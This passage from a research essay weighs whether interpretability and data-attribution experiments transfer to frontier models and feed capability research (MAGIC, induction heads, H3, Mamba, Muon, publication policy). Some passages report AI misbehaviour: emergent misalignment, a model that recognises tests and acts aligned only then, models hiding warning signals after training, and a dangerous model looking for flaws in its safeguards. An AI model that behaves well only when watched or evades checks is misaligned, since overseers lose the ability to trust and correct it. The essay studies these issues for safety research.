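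They also suggest using the method to align models during pretraining by selecting text that promotes good behaviour. The choice of test questions determines what the selection improves, so the same procedure works for either purpose.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

TRAK estimates the effect of training examples using networks that have already been trained. A more exact approach is to calculate how the finished model would change if one training example had counted slightly more from the start. Calculating this quantity, called a *metagradient*, means working backwards through every update in the run. Storing all the intermediate states takes terabytes even for handwritten digits. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues store only a few of these states and recreate the others by rerunning short stretches of training.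 They used metagradients to select data for an image-and-text model and a two-billion-weight language model, and to design poisoning attacks much stronger than earlier ones.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applied the same technique to attribution. MAGIC predicts what one particular run would have produced with slightly different data, whereas datamodels predict the average result over many seeds. When the researchers removed a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier low-compute methods. It reached 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC becomes less accurate when the researchers remove more data, because the calculation assumes a small change.

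For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times the compute of one training run. This makes it very well suited to explaining one worrying answer, but covering all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, losing much of the saving over repeated retraining. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute by measuring well-chosen combinations of test examples and reconstructing the individual results, but they tested the method only on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

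Long training runs cause a more serious problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a full run of about 30,000 steps with an 86-million-weight model, the numbers in the calculation grew too large for the computer to handle. Capping them gave usable scores, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a 152-million-weight model.

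Rankings of individual pieces of text also barely correlated (below 0.09) between runs with different seeds or optimisers. Broad patterns were more consistent. For example, worked examples were consistently among the most influential kinds of text, and deleting all of them stopped the larger model from learning the task. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend drawing conclusions about kinds of data rather than single pieces. DsDm may have avoided some of this problem by averaging over four models and many test questions.

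### Tracing misalignment to bad advice

Researchers have also used attribution to study *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They scored the examples with an approximate gradient method, removed a fifth of them and retrained 12 times for each condition.

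Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 per cent. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent, while removing a random fifth made little difference. A standard classifier of harmful text was worse at finding the influential examples. The scores are clearly informative, but removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate by only five points, which left most of the misalignment in place. Training on just 5 per cent of the examples was enough to produce the full effect. Scores from one model also worked less well for filtering another model's data.

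Whole documents may be the wrong unit to measure. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Penalising about 2 per cent of tokens during training reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency.

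### Who built on the expensive study

Some later work builds on the datamodels study, while other work only cites it or reached similar results independently. TRAK reused the study's test and its finding that few examples matter. DsDm used the datamodels framework to choose data and TRAK to do the calculations. MAGIC and its 2026 successor use the study's formulation and score, but their method of calculation comes from older work on differentiating through training. Each of these projects included at least one member of the original team, so the ideas spread largely through those researchers.

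*DAiSy* (2026), a method for choosing pretraining data during training, cites both the datamodels study and DsDm, but that alone doesn't show that it needed either. *DataRater*, by Calian, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), started from research on *meta-learning*, in which a system learns how to improve training. Its filter reduced the compute needed to train a billion-weight model by up to 46.6 per cent on low-quality data, but helped little on C4. The 46.6 per cent figure accounts for running the filter but not for training it, which took more than half as much compute as training one such model.

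The second premise of the argument for impractical experiments, that nobody can extract a version that needs little compute, therefore failed here. That version also improved capability, which is a more direct form of spillover than attracting people to a field or inspiring a later idea. The original experiment provided a target and evidence that a simple sum of scores could come close to it. Researchers then developed methods that reached the target with little compute and without the four million networks.

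It is harder to say how much sooner better data selection arrived as a result. Statisticians had formulas for the influence of single data points decades earlier, and DataRater suggests that a company could have reached similar savings anyway. Matlin and colleagues, some of whom received support from AI safety programmes, argue that attribution should guide pretraining, but they say it still has to outperform selection methods that use less compute, in comparisons that count all the compute involved. Attribution tools are becoming routine. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution in large language models, is on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest earlier tools.

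Ilyas and colleagues wanted to understand how training data shapes predictions, and they published their data for others to use. They never tried to keep their findings from people building more capable models.

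## Whether the findings hold in frontier models

Data attribution reached language models with more than a billion weights because researchers found a way to approximate it with far less compute. Nobody has run the exhaustive methods themselves on a frontier model, so their value for alignment depends on what carries over from small networks to large ones. Four different things could:

- A *mechanism* transfers if a large model does a job in the same way as a small one.
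- A *method* transfers if a procedure that researchers developed on small networks also works on large ones, whatever it finds there.
- A *warning* transfers if a standard of evidence that failed on a small network is unreliable on large ones too.
- A *general law* transfers if a relationship that holds in small networks, such as one between size and error, also predicts what happens in large ones.

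| Experiment | What could transfer | Evidence in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | A mechanism: numbers on circles | Models with 6 to 8 billion weights use circles, but may not add in the same way |
| Counting circuits | A warning: several circuits can pass the same test | Confirmed in models with up to 1.7 billion weights |
| Compact proofs | A method for grading explanations | Informative bounds for single layers, none for a whole language model |
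| ARC's small networks | A warning that naming neurons may not explain errors, and a method for estimating accuracy | The method works on some random networks but not yet on trained ones |
| Sparse transformers | A method, and perhaps mechanisms shared with dense models | Early tests of bridges to small dense models |
| Guessing weights | A general law: volume predicts what training finds | Mixed results, mostly in small image classifiers |
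| Retraining on subsets | A method, in approximate form | Chose useful training text for a 1.3-billion-weight model |

None of the models in the table is close to today's frontier. The warning about circuits has some of the best evidence, because several groups found the same problem in language models. Researchers still disagree about the volume hypothesis even for small networks, so its evidence is among the weakest.

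A mechanism found in a small model can carry over to larger models in some respects but not others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five things to compare between models: what a mechanism does, when it develops in training, where it sits, how it interacts with other parts, and which structures in the weights it corresponds to. For example, Trott found that larger models start attending to the previous token earlier in training, and that this attention rises more steeply and peaks higher. A study of when an ability appears in a small model could therefore identify the right mechanism but misjudge when it develops in a larger one.

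### Why a small counterexample counts for more than a small success

A single network can refute a rule that is supposed to hold for networks in general. For example, one XOR network with 85 circuits that each reproduce its behaviour perfectly refutes the rule that such a circuit must be the one the network uses. If the rule had picked out the right circuit in that network, this would have been much weaker evidence, because the rule could still have failed on another network.

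Méloux and colleagues pointed out that anyone who still trusts the rule in language models has to show why the problem would disappear there. People can also tell most easily that a test has failed when the network is small, because they can check every case. In a language model, a wrong explanation that passes the test may be mistaken for a discovery.

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a post about choosing alignment projects, describes a counterexample of this kind from work on *unlearning*, which means training a model to appear ignorant of something. Researchers wanted a digit classifier to keep recognising 0 and 1 but forget 2 to 9. They fine-tuned it until its outputs on every digit almost exactly matched those of a network that had never been trained on 2 to 9. The fine-tuned network relearned the missing digits much more easily than the other network, so it still held information about them.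 Testing only a model's outputs on the relevant data therefore can't guarantee that the model has forgotten anything. The researchers later got essentially the same result with language models.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a search that finds nothing. If researchers look for a dangerous behaviour in small models and don't see it, they have shown only that it doesn't appear at every size. The reasoning also matters less when small networks are the harder case, as very narrow ones are for ARC's estimation method.

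### Should a good idea work at every size?

*Omniscaling to MNIST* proposes a rule that any method which will work on powerful future systems should also work on a small classifier of handwritten digits. One reason is that such tests are fast, since a single graphics processor can train 256 of these classifiers in 15 seconds. The other is that the rule excludes ideas that depend on quirks of current language models, which future systems may not share.

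The post gives examples from its writer's own projects. *Gradient routing* controls which parts of a network learn from which data, so that particular abilities end up in known places. It worked on MNIST within hours of someone thinking of it, and the team later extended it to language models. *Subliminal learning* was found in language models first. Researchers found that a GPT model could pick up a preference for a particular animal by training on ordinary-looking numbers that another GPT model had generated. They then got a similar effect in digit classifiers, which suggested that it wasn't just an oddity of language models.

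These examples are encouraging, but they are successes picked by someone who likes the approach. A fair test would also include the ideas that worked on MNIST and then failed on language models.

The writer considers the rule useful but not strictly true. Language models use structure in language that pictures of digits don't have, and some properties, such as the ability to do AI research, exist only in large systems. One reader objected that even a very simple statistical model can classify pictures of digits, so networks trained on them may do nothing interesting, and good ideas may fail on them for that reason alone. The reader recommended slightly harder datasets, which still take very little compute.

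### Measured transfer between sizes

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models of different sizes represent text in similar ways. They trained a linear map to translate the internal state of a small model into that of a larger one from the same family, then started a computation in the small model and finished it in the large one. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium model alone. The combined model therefore performed about as well as the small one, with none of the larger model's advantage. Going from Gemma-2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone.

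They also used these maps to move sparse autoencoders to larger models. The transferred autoencoders were clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model, but in a pair of small Pythia models, starting from them cut the compute needed for further training by 30 to 50 per cent. Directions that make Gemma answer in another language transferred well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Features found in a small model seem to be a useful starting point for finding those of a larger one, but researchers then have to correct them on the larger model.

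For circuits, the results depend heavily on the pair of models. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, scored how much each attention head and layer of neurons in a small model matters for a task. They then learned a mapping that turns these scores into predictions for a larger model. To test a prediction, they kept the highest-scoring parts of the larger model working normally and disrupted the rest. These are the results on multiple-choice questions, where a higher score is better:

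| Models | Circuit predicted from small model | Circuit found directly | Random mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

Shao and colleagues describe these scores as recovering 103, 50 and 33 per cent of the direct result, but those percentages credit the method with the 0.25 that a random mapping also gets. Subtracting 0.25 from both scores lowers the last two figures to about 34 and 14 per cent. The tie in the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because the direct method did badly there. Learning the mapping requires running the larger model too, so the method can reduce the work of studying a large model but not eliminate it.

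*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports a clearer case of a small-model finding failing to hold in larger models. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Research on models with one to three layers had suggested that these heads are the main reason a language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with *function vector heads*, which carry a compact summary of the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. In models with over a billion weights, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, as long as the most important function vector heads stayed intact. Ablating function vector heads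 lowered accuracy substantially.

Model size explains only part of the disagreement. The earlier research used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in most of the larger models. The heads were present in larger models too, but the claim about what they are for depended partly on the choice of measure, and using a larger model wouldn't have fixed that.

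Circuits in larger models may also be easier to find than people assume. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many attention heads he had to ablate to destroy most of a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. It took 22 to 28 in the two larger Pythia models, but only 2 to 6 in three Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights. In Qwen2.5, several heads share some of their components, as they do in most deployed frontier models. The result is promising for finding circuits in such models, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because disabling a shared component disrupts several heads at once and the two families had different training data.

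Transfer matters most for alignment failures, and someone who tests only small models could easily miss one and conclude that the training was safe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment by fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code, comparing each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, and repeating the experiment with a second seed. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, became more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, but it comes from only 13 models, few of them very large.

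Misalignment probably doesn't start at a fixed model size. Paulo and colleagues produced a lot of it in a seven-billion-parameter model by training it on bad career advice, so a small model may reproduce the failure if researchers choose the right data.

Research on grokking in toy models may still help explain larger models. In grokking, a network changes long after it has mastered its training questions. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had compared it to grokking, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared. The similar timing makes the comparison more plausible but doesn't show that the two have the same cause.

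The best evidence for a general law comes from outside the seven lines of research. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a toy model to compress thousands of features into a much smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then reconstruct them. The features have to overlap, and when they greatly outnumber the dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/*m*. The error should therefore halve each time *m* doubles. In the toy model, this held for many distributions of feature frequency, provided the network represented nearly all the features.

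Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models fit the small model's prediction. This is impressive because the small model has no attention layers and was not trained on text. But other theories also predict that loss falls smoothly with size, so the match is better evidence for the scaling law than for superposition as its cause.

### Full understanding or tests on current models

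In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team, led by Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular-addition study, was disappointed with how little such ambitious work had achieved, including its own. Most existing tools also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as long chains of reasoning, and the team saw no sign that interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier use.

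Meanwhile, models had started doing things that researchers could previously only speculate about. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model, it measured a misalignment rate of 0 per cent, because the model had become good at recognising tests. The researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda points out that they got this result without a near-complete understanding of the model. His team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and found them good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than much simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

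The team now recommends *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for problems with future ones. It holds projects on toy models, and even on GPT-2 small, to a higher standard because researchers can too easily study quirks that don't generalise. It still regards full reverse-engineering as one of several reasonable bets.

Leo Gao, first author on the sparse-transformer study, made the opposite case a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues that understanding is most valuable when a model's behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether it is scheming. He also expects future systems to look very different from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. He concedes that sparse training can't scale to frontier models, but thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1 would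 teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

The DeepMind team notes that the direction subtracted in the Sonnet experiment might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened, but ruling it out requires a better understanding of the direction than subtracting it did.

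One reader replied to Gao that nobody can fully understand a frontier model, because it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question about the model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it changes the answer. The reader saw little difference between Gao's approach and DeepMind's if Gao would settle for explanations that are only more reliable than today's. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that developers who train a model against a warning signal also teach it to hide the signal. If developers could explain the cause, they might be able to fix the problem without relying on the signal.

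Partial explanations also raise a problem for transfer. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier published dialogue, one participant pointed out that GPT-2 small gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance when both are measured against a very crude baseline. An explanation that accounts for 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what GPT-2 can also do, and omit everything that makes GPT-4 dangerous. This participant thought explanations of large models would need to account for about 99 per cent of performance. The other replied that much of the relevant difference lies in a few places where GPT-4 succeeds and the weaker model fails. If so, researchers could study those places directly, but they would need the large model.

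Some defenders of toy models compare them to the simpler organisms studied in biology. Mendel worked out rules of heredity by counting traits in peas, and medical researchers test drugs on mice before people. On this view, researchers don't have to assume that small networks resemble large ones. They can learn what a complete explanation looks like where they can check it, then find out which principles hold at larger sizes. The comparison is fair, but many drugs that work in mice fail in people, and medicine has an established system of trials for finding out which. The closest equivalents for neural networks are scattered studies of a few models at a time, like those above.

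*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to DeepMind's standard itself. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but proxy tasks compare the result with simple methods that skip that work. The essay argues that the projects that survive will be those that improve a score, even if they explain very little. Its example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. The tool's developers warn that it can describe structure that isn't there, so it might score well on a safety task while giving a false account of the model.

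DeepMind's best answer to the objection is that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to find it. Another such task is to predict correctly how a model will respond to a new intervention. Choosing tasks like these mostly answers the objection, though simple methods can sometimes succeed at them too. DeepMind acknowledges that some solutions to the hidden-goal task were essentially clever searches through a dataset that included obviously suspicious training documents, and it is unsure whether this would work in a real case.

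People who study toy networks need their findings to hold in larger ones, and DeepMind's team needs methods that work on today's models to keep working on future models, which it expects to differ in many ways. If powerful AI turns out to be a scaled-up version of current language models, it will be closer to the models DeepMind's team studies than to toy networks. If it has a different design, facts that hold for neural networks of every size are more likely to remain useful than facts about the language models of 2025.

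## Whether the findings stay out of capability research

A fact that holds for neural networks of every size is as useful to engineers as to alignment researchers. The best-documented example is the induction head. Researchers at Anthropic discovered it in very small transformers, and others then used it to design replacements for attention.

### From induction heads to new architectures

If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later says "Mrs", an induction head raises the logit for "Okafor". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that two attention heads in different layers produce this behaviour:

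1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The position of "Okafor" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head searches for a position with that record, finds "Okafor" and raises its logit.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Anthropic's researchers had found it in two-layer attention-only transformers but not in one-layer ones, because it needs two layers.

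Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain most *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They studied 34 transformers and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning abruptly improved. Ablations supported the explanation in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. The researchers did this work for safety reasons, because dangerous abilities might also appear abruptly and in-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after reading a long text.

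Engineers were interested for a different reason. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. *State space models* avoid this by keeping a running summary *x*, which they update with each new input *u* to produce an output *y*:

- *xᵢ* = *Axᵢ*₋₁ + *Buᵢ*
- *yᵢ* = *Cxᵢ* + *Duᵢ*

The work grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but these models were worse than transformers at predicting language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a model sees a marker followed by a token, and has to repeat the token when the marker reappears. In *associative recall*, it reads pairs such as a 2, c 4, b 3 and d 1, and has to answer 2 when it sees "a" again. They compared two-layer models:

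| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated state spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, their new design | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The H3 researchers concluded that existing state space models lacked the ability to remember what followed a particular event and to compare tokens at different positions. They designed H3 to do both. To store the pair "a 2", one state space model keeps the previous token in memory. When "2" arrives, H3 multiplies it by that memory, which lets it through because the previous token was "a". Another state space model then holds the "2" for the rest of the sequence, and a second multiplication releases it when "a" returns.

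H3 also did better than the older state space models on real text. Fu and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With about 125 million weights, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models and 20.6 for a transformer.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, extended this approach with harder recall tasks and new ones, such as counting and arithmetic. Each task took at most a few minutes to run on ordinary hardware. The designs that did best on these tasks also did best on real text. With 355 million weights, their design, Hyena, almost matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) using about 18 per cent less training compute. A smaller version saved almost no compute. Poli and colleagues also report that Hyena ran 100 times faster than highly optimised attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, though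 it was slower on sequences of a few thousand.

Hyena's developers say in their announcement that it "would not have been possible" without several earlier lines of work, including "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". They cite the induction-head paper, the discovery of grokking, and the study of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues.

### How much the interpretability work contributed

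The work on modular addition made no obvious contribution to Hyena beyond inspiration. Hyena uses Fourier transforms, which also break signals into waves, but only as a standard way to speed up its calculations.

Induction heads contributed more, because they gave engineers a reason to think their models lacked recall. But researchers had used associative recall as a test years before anyone described induction heads. Results from the H3 study also suggest that its new layer, whose design was inspired by induction heads, mattered less than it first appears. Gated state spaces had done badly on both tasks, yet adding two attention layers improved their perplexity from 24.0 to 19.8, which beat the transformer. H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, an improvement of only 0.2.

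Neither H3 nor Hyena has become a standard part of large language models, as far as published designs show. Their influence continued through *hybrid* models, which mix attention with layers that need less computation on long texts. Together AI combined parts of Hyena and transformers in StripedHyena, and reported better quality than transformers for the same training compute. Tri Dao, one of the two lead authors on H3, later developed Mamba with Albert Gu, whose layer builds on H3's. Alibaba and Nvidia have since released hybrid language models whose layers come mostly from later designs such as Mamba. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* quotes one open hybrid model's developers, who conclude that such models now outperform transformers on benchmarks and long texts.

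A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had kept working at larger scale. An alignment researcher had argued that designs like H3 were very unlikely to improve frontier models, but said this argument seemed much weaker after Mamba matched the training efficiency of good transformers. Interpretability still deserves only a small share of the credit for Mamba. Mamba's designers needed years of work on state space models and fast GPU code, and they could have used recall tasks without knowing how a transformer solves them.

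Findings from small models can help capability research even when they transfer only in part to larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter little for learning from examples in larger models, so the original claim about what they do held only in part. The tasks were still useful to engineers, because a test only has to rank designs correctly. Larger models do use induction heads for the kind of pattern in the tests. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing on artificial sequences, and severely impaired a model with 3 billion.

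### How spillover happens

H3 prompted alignment researchers to debate in 2023 whether they should publish interpretability work at all. They distinguished three ways in which such work could speed up AI:

- *Direct insight*: an attempt to make a network easier to understand also makes it more capable. They knew of no example, and sparse transformers have since gone the other way, needing far more compute for the same ability.
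- *Motivation*: a finding gives somebody else an idea, as induction heads did for H3.
- *Better tools*: engineers use interpretability to find faults sooner, so they can try more changes in the same time.

The research can also contribute to capabilities less directly. Interesting results attract people to AI, and interpretability teaches skills that companies pay well for, so some of its researchers later move to capability work. Publication can also do harm without making any model more capable. If researchers publish a test for deception, a developer may train a model to pass it without making the model honest. Future models may also learn from published work how people check them.

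The datamodels study took a route that this list leaves out, because members of the original team, rather than outsiders, found its use for language models.

### How large the spillover is

Hendrycks has argued that research on making networks transparent has had practically no spillover. He asks for an example of a major advance that it decisively influenced, and says imagining a connection is not evidence of one. People usually cite Hyena, which is a better example of influence than of decisive influence. His standard is reasonable for judging the past, but it will miss any effect that nobody writes down.

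Other researchers think that most of interpretability's effect on capabilities goes unrecorded. They compare the field to a good linear algebra textbook, which has surely helped people build better models, though nobody can name one of those models. As an example, they point out that many machine-learning courses assign articles by Chris Olah, a founder of the field. One reply is that the intuitions that matter most for capabilities come from elsewhere. Neither side can measure this, and the fact that a course assigns an article is weak evidence that it helped anyone train a better model.

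A more worrying argument is that interpretability has had little spillover into capability research because it hasn't worked very well. Someone who understood a language model well enough to write an equally good one by hand would probably also know how to improve it. On this view, interpretability becomes more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for alignment, so the limited spillover so far is weak evidence of what would happen if it succeeded.

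Some researchers answer with a rough calculation. Suppose safety researchers make up 10 per cent of all AI researchers and, if they ignore spillover, advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. A month of their work then brings capabilities forward by about 1 per cent of a month. Even if a month of faster capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the harm is only 10 per cent of the benefit.

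The calculation is more useful for a whole field than for one project, because a few findings probably account for most of the impact. The 10 per cent share may also be too low for the past. People worried about AI safety helped to found some of the leading AI companies, and if that counts as spillover, it outweighs every paper discussed here.

In 2026, some researchers argued that when safety researchers improve general abilities such as programming and AI research, the time taken from neglected problems matters more than the help given to capability research. AI companies already spend enormous amounts on these abilities and would soon have made the same improvements anyway, so the safety work speeds up progress only slightly. These researchers worry more about abilities that companies aren't trying to improve but a dangerous model could use, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around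 it.

Nobody else is going to count the circuits in an XOR network, so the work isn't redundant. But a researcher who does it gives up other safety work that may be more valuable, and contributing little to capability research can't make up for that.

### Whether to publish

*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* recommends that researchers keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. It proposes a network of people from different organisations who share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance frontier capabilities. The essay acknowledges that less sharing would slow research.

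Opponents of secrecy think it would slow interpretability far more than capabilities, because so many more people work on capabilities. Interpretability also depends on software, which improves when thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. Nanda wants a large academic field and thinks barriers to sharing would harm it. He co-wrote both the induction-head paper and the modular-addition study, so he has seen one finding influence architecture directly and the other credited mainly as inspiration.

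A compromise is to decide case by case. A researcher with a finding that might advance capabilities first shows it to a few trusted people, and publishes it widely only if they see little risk. This is sensible for a surprising explanation of why networks learn, but unnecessary for one more example of a circuit. Such review works less well for early steps whose use isn't obvious. In 2022, a careful reader of the datamodels study, which involved training millions of small image classifiers, might well have judged it safe to publish.

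Secrecy would also have had a price in that case, since other researchers would have lost the study's standard for judging attribution methods.

### What high cost protects

The only protection against spillover into capability research is that a method costs much more than the standard alternative. Cheaper computation doesn't change this ratio. When prices fall, sparse and dense transformers both become cheaper to train, so a sparse one still costs the same multiple of a dense one and companies have no new reason to switch. A better algorithm can give them a reason by lowering the relative cost, and one arrived for datamodels within about a year.

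Using a lot of compute in an experiment does not keep its findings out of capability research. The rule that an induction head follows fits on one line, and engineers can use it without repeating any of the 50,000 ablations. A recent result about the same heads is just as easy to use. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. That could be a reason to begin training on short texts and lengthen them later. The finding probably won't speed up developers' work, because they already do this, not because of the compute the experiment took.

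The seven lines of research differ in what they offer people who never repeat the experiments:

| Experiment | What others can use | Effect on capability research so far |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | A description of how a network adds | Credited as inspiration for Hyena |
| Counting circuits | A warning about a common test | No clear case |
| Compact proofs | A way to grade explanations | No clear case |
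| ARC's small networks | Estimation methods for random networks | No clear case |
| Sparse transformers | Training recipes and readable circuits | No clear case |
| Guessing weights | Evidence about what optimisers contribute | No clear case |
| Retraining on subsets | A standard for judging data attribution | Better selection of training text |

The clearest spillover into capability research came from the datamodels study, one of the experiments that used the most compute, so high compute use did not predict low spillover. It is encouraging that we found no spillover from five of the studies, but several of them date from 2025 or 2026, and H3 shows that influence can take a few years to reach large models.

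Results from cheap experiments can reach frontier training much faster. In 2024, Keller Jordan and collaborators developed an optimiser called Muon in contests to train small models as quickly as possible. An ordinary optimiser often changes a weight matrix a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Muon evens out the sizes of these changes while keeping their directions. It cut the record time for training a small classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor. It also set a speed record for training a model the size of GPT-2 small.

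Within a year, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had adapted Muon for large models. It reported that Muon needed about half the training compute of AdamW, the usual optimizer, and used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights.

Muon was practical from the start and didn't come from interpretability or alignment research. Its developers measured how quickly a model learned, which companies also want to improve, whereas companies aren't trying to increase the number of circuits in a model. This difference in purpose seems to explain whether findings reach capability research better than model size or the cost of the experiments does.

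### When AI systems look for the shortcut

The argument for impractical experiments depends on nobody finding a version of the method that needs little compute. Whether someone finds one depends partly on how many people look. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

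Finding a shortcut for an exhaustive method is often a well-specified task, because the exhaustive method supplies the right answers. An AI system that has the measured effects of retraining on thousands of data subsets can propose an approximation, score it against those measurements and try again, without a person judging each attempt. An exact count of a network's correct answers can likewise be used to score methods that estimate accuracy. These scores are more reliable when researchers carry out the exhaustive experiment more carefully.

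Automated research won't make it feasible to guess a language model's weights at random, but an AI system could look for shortcuts that don't require guessing. Mingard and colleagues used one such shortcut when they replaced guessing with a mathematical approximation.

Automation would help safety researchers too. AI systems might discover a method people have missed for quickly producing compact proofs or finding every important circuit. But the benefits are hard to confine to safety research, because a system that can design and run experiments on small networks doesn't need many changes to search for a better optimiser. The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries that Resolution, a well-funded organisation that plans to automate alignment research, will produce a lot of capability progress as a result.

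This also matters for pauses in AI development. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. This exemption is good for alignment, since all the experiments in the table could go on. It also allows work like Muon and the recall tasks that led to H3, so a company could end such a pause with better methods for its next large model.

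A compute limit on small experiments would not separate alignment research from capability research. When the Muon optimiser first set the record for training the GPT-2-sized model, the run took about 25 minutes on eight graphics processors. The sweep that compared the Clock and Pizza algorithms for addition used 226 days of processor time, enough for more than a thousand such runs if we ignore differences between the processors. A limit would have had to be far stricter to block Muon than to block the study of addition. A rule would have to consider what an experiment is meant to improve, which is harder to check than how much compute it uses.

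Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. The wait addresses automated research more directly than a delay in pretraining does, because it restricts what the model works on. But somebody still has to decide whether a study of how networks learn counts as capability research.

### Findings that mainly help safety

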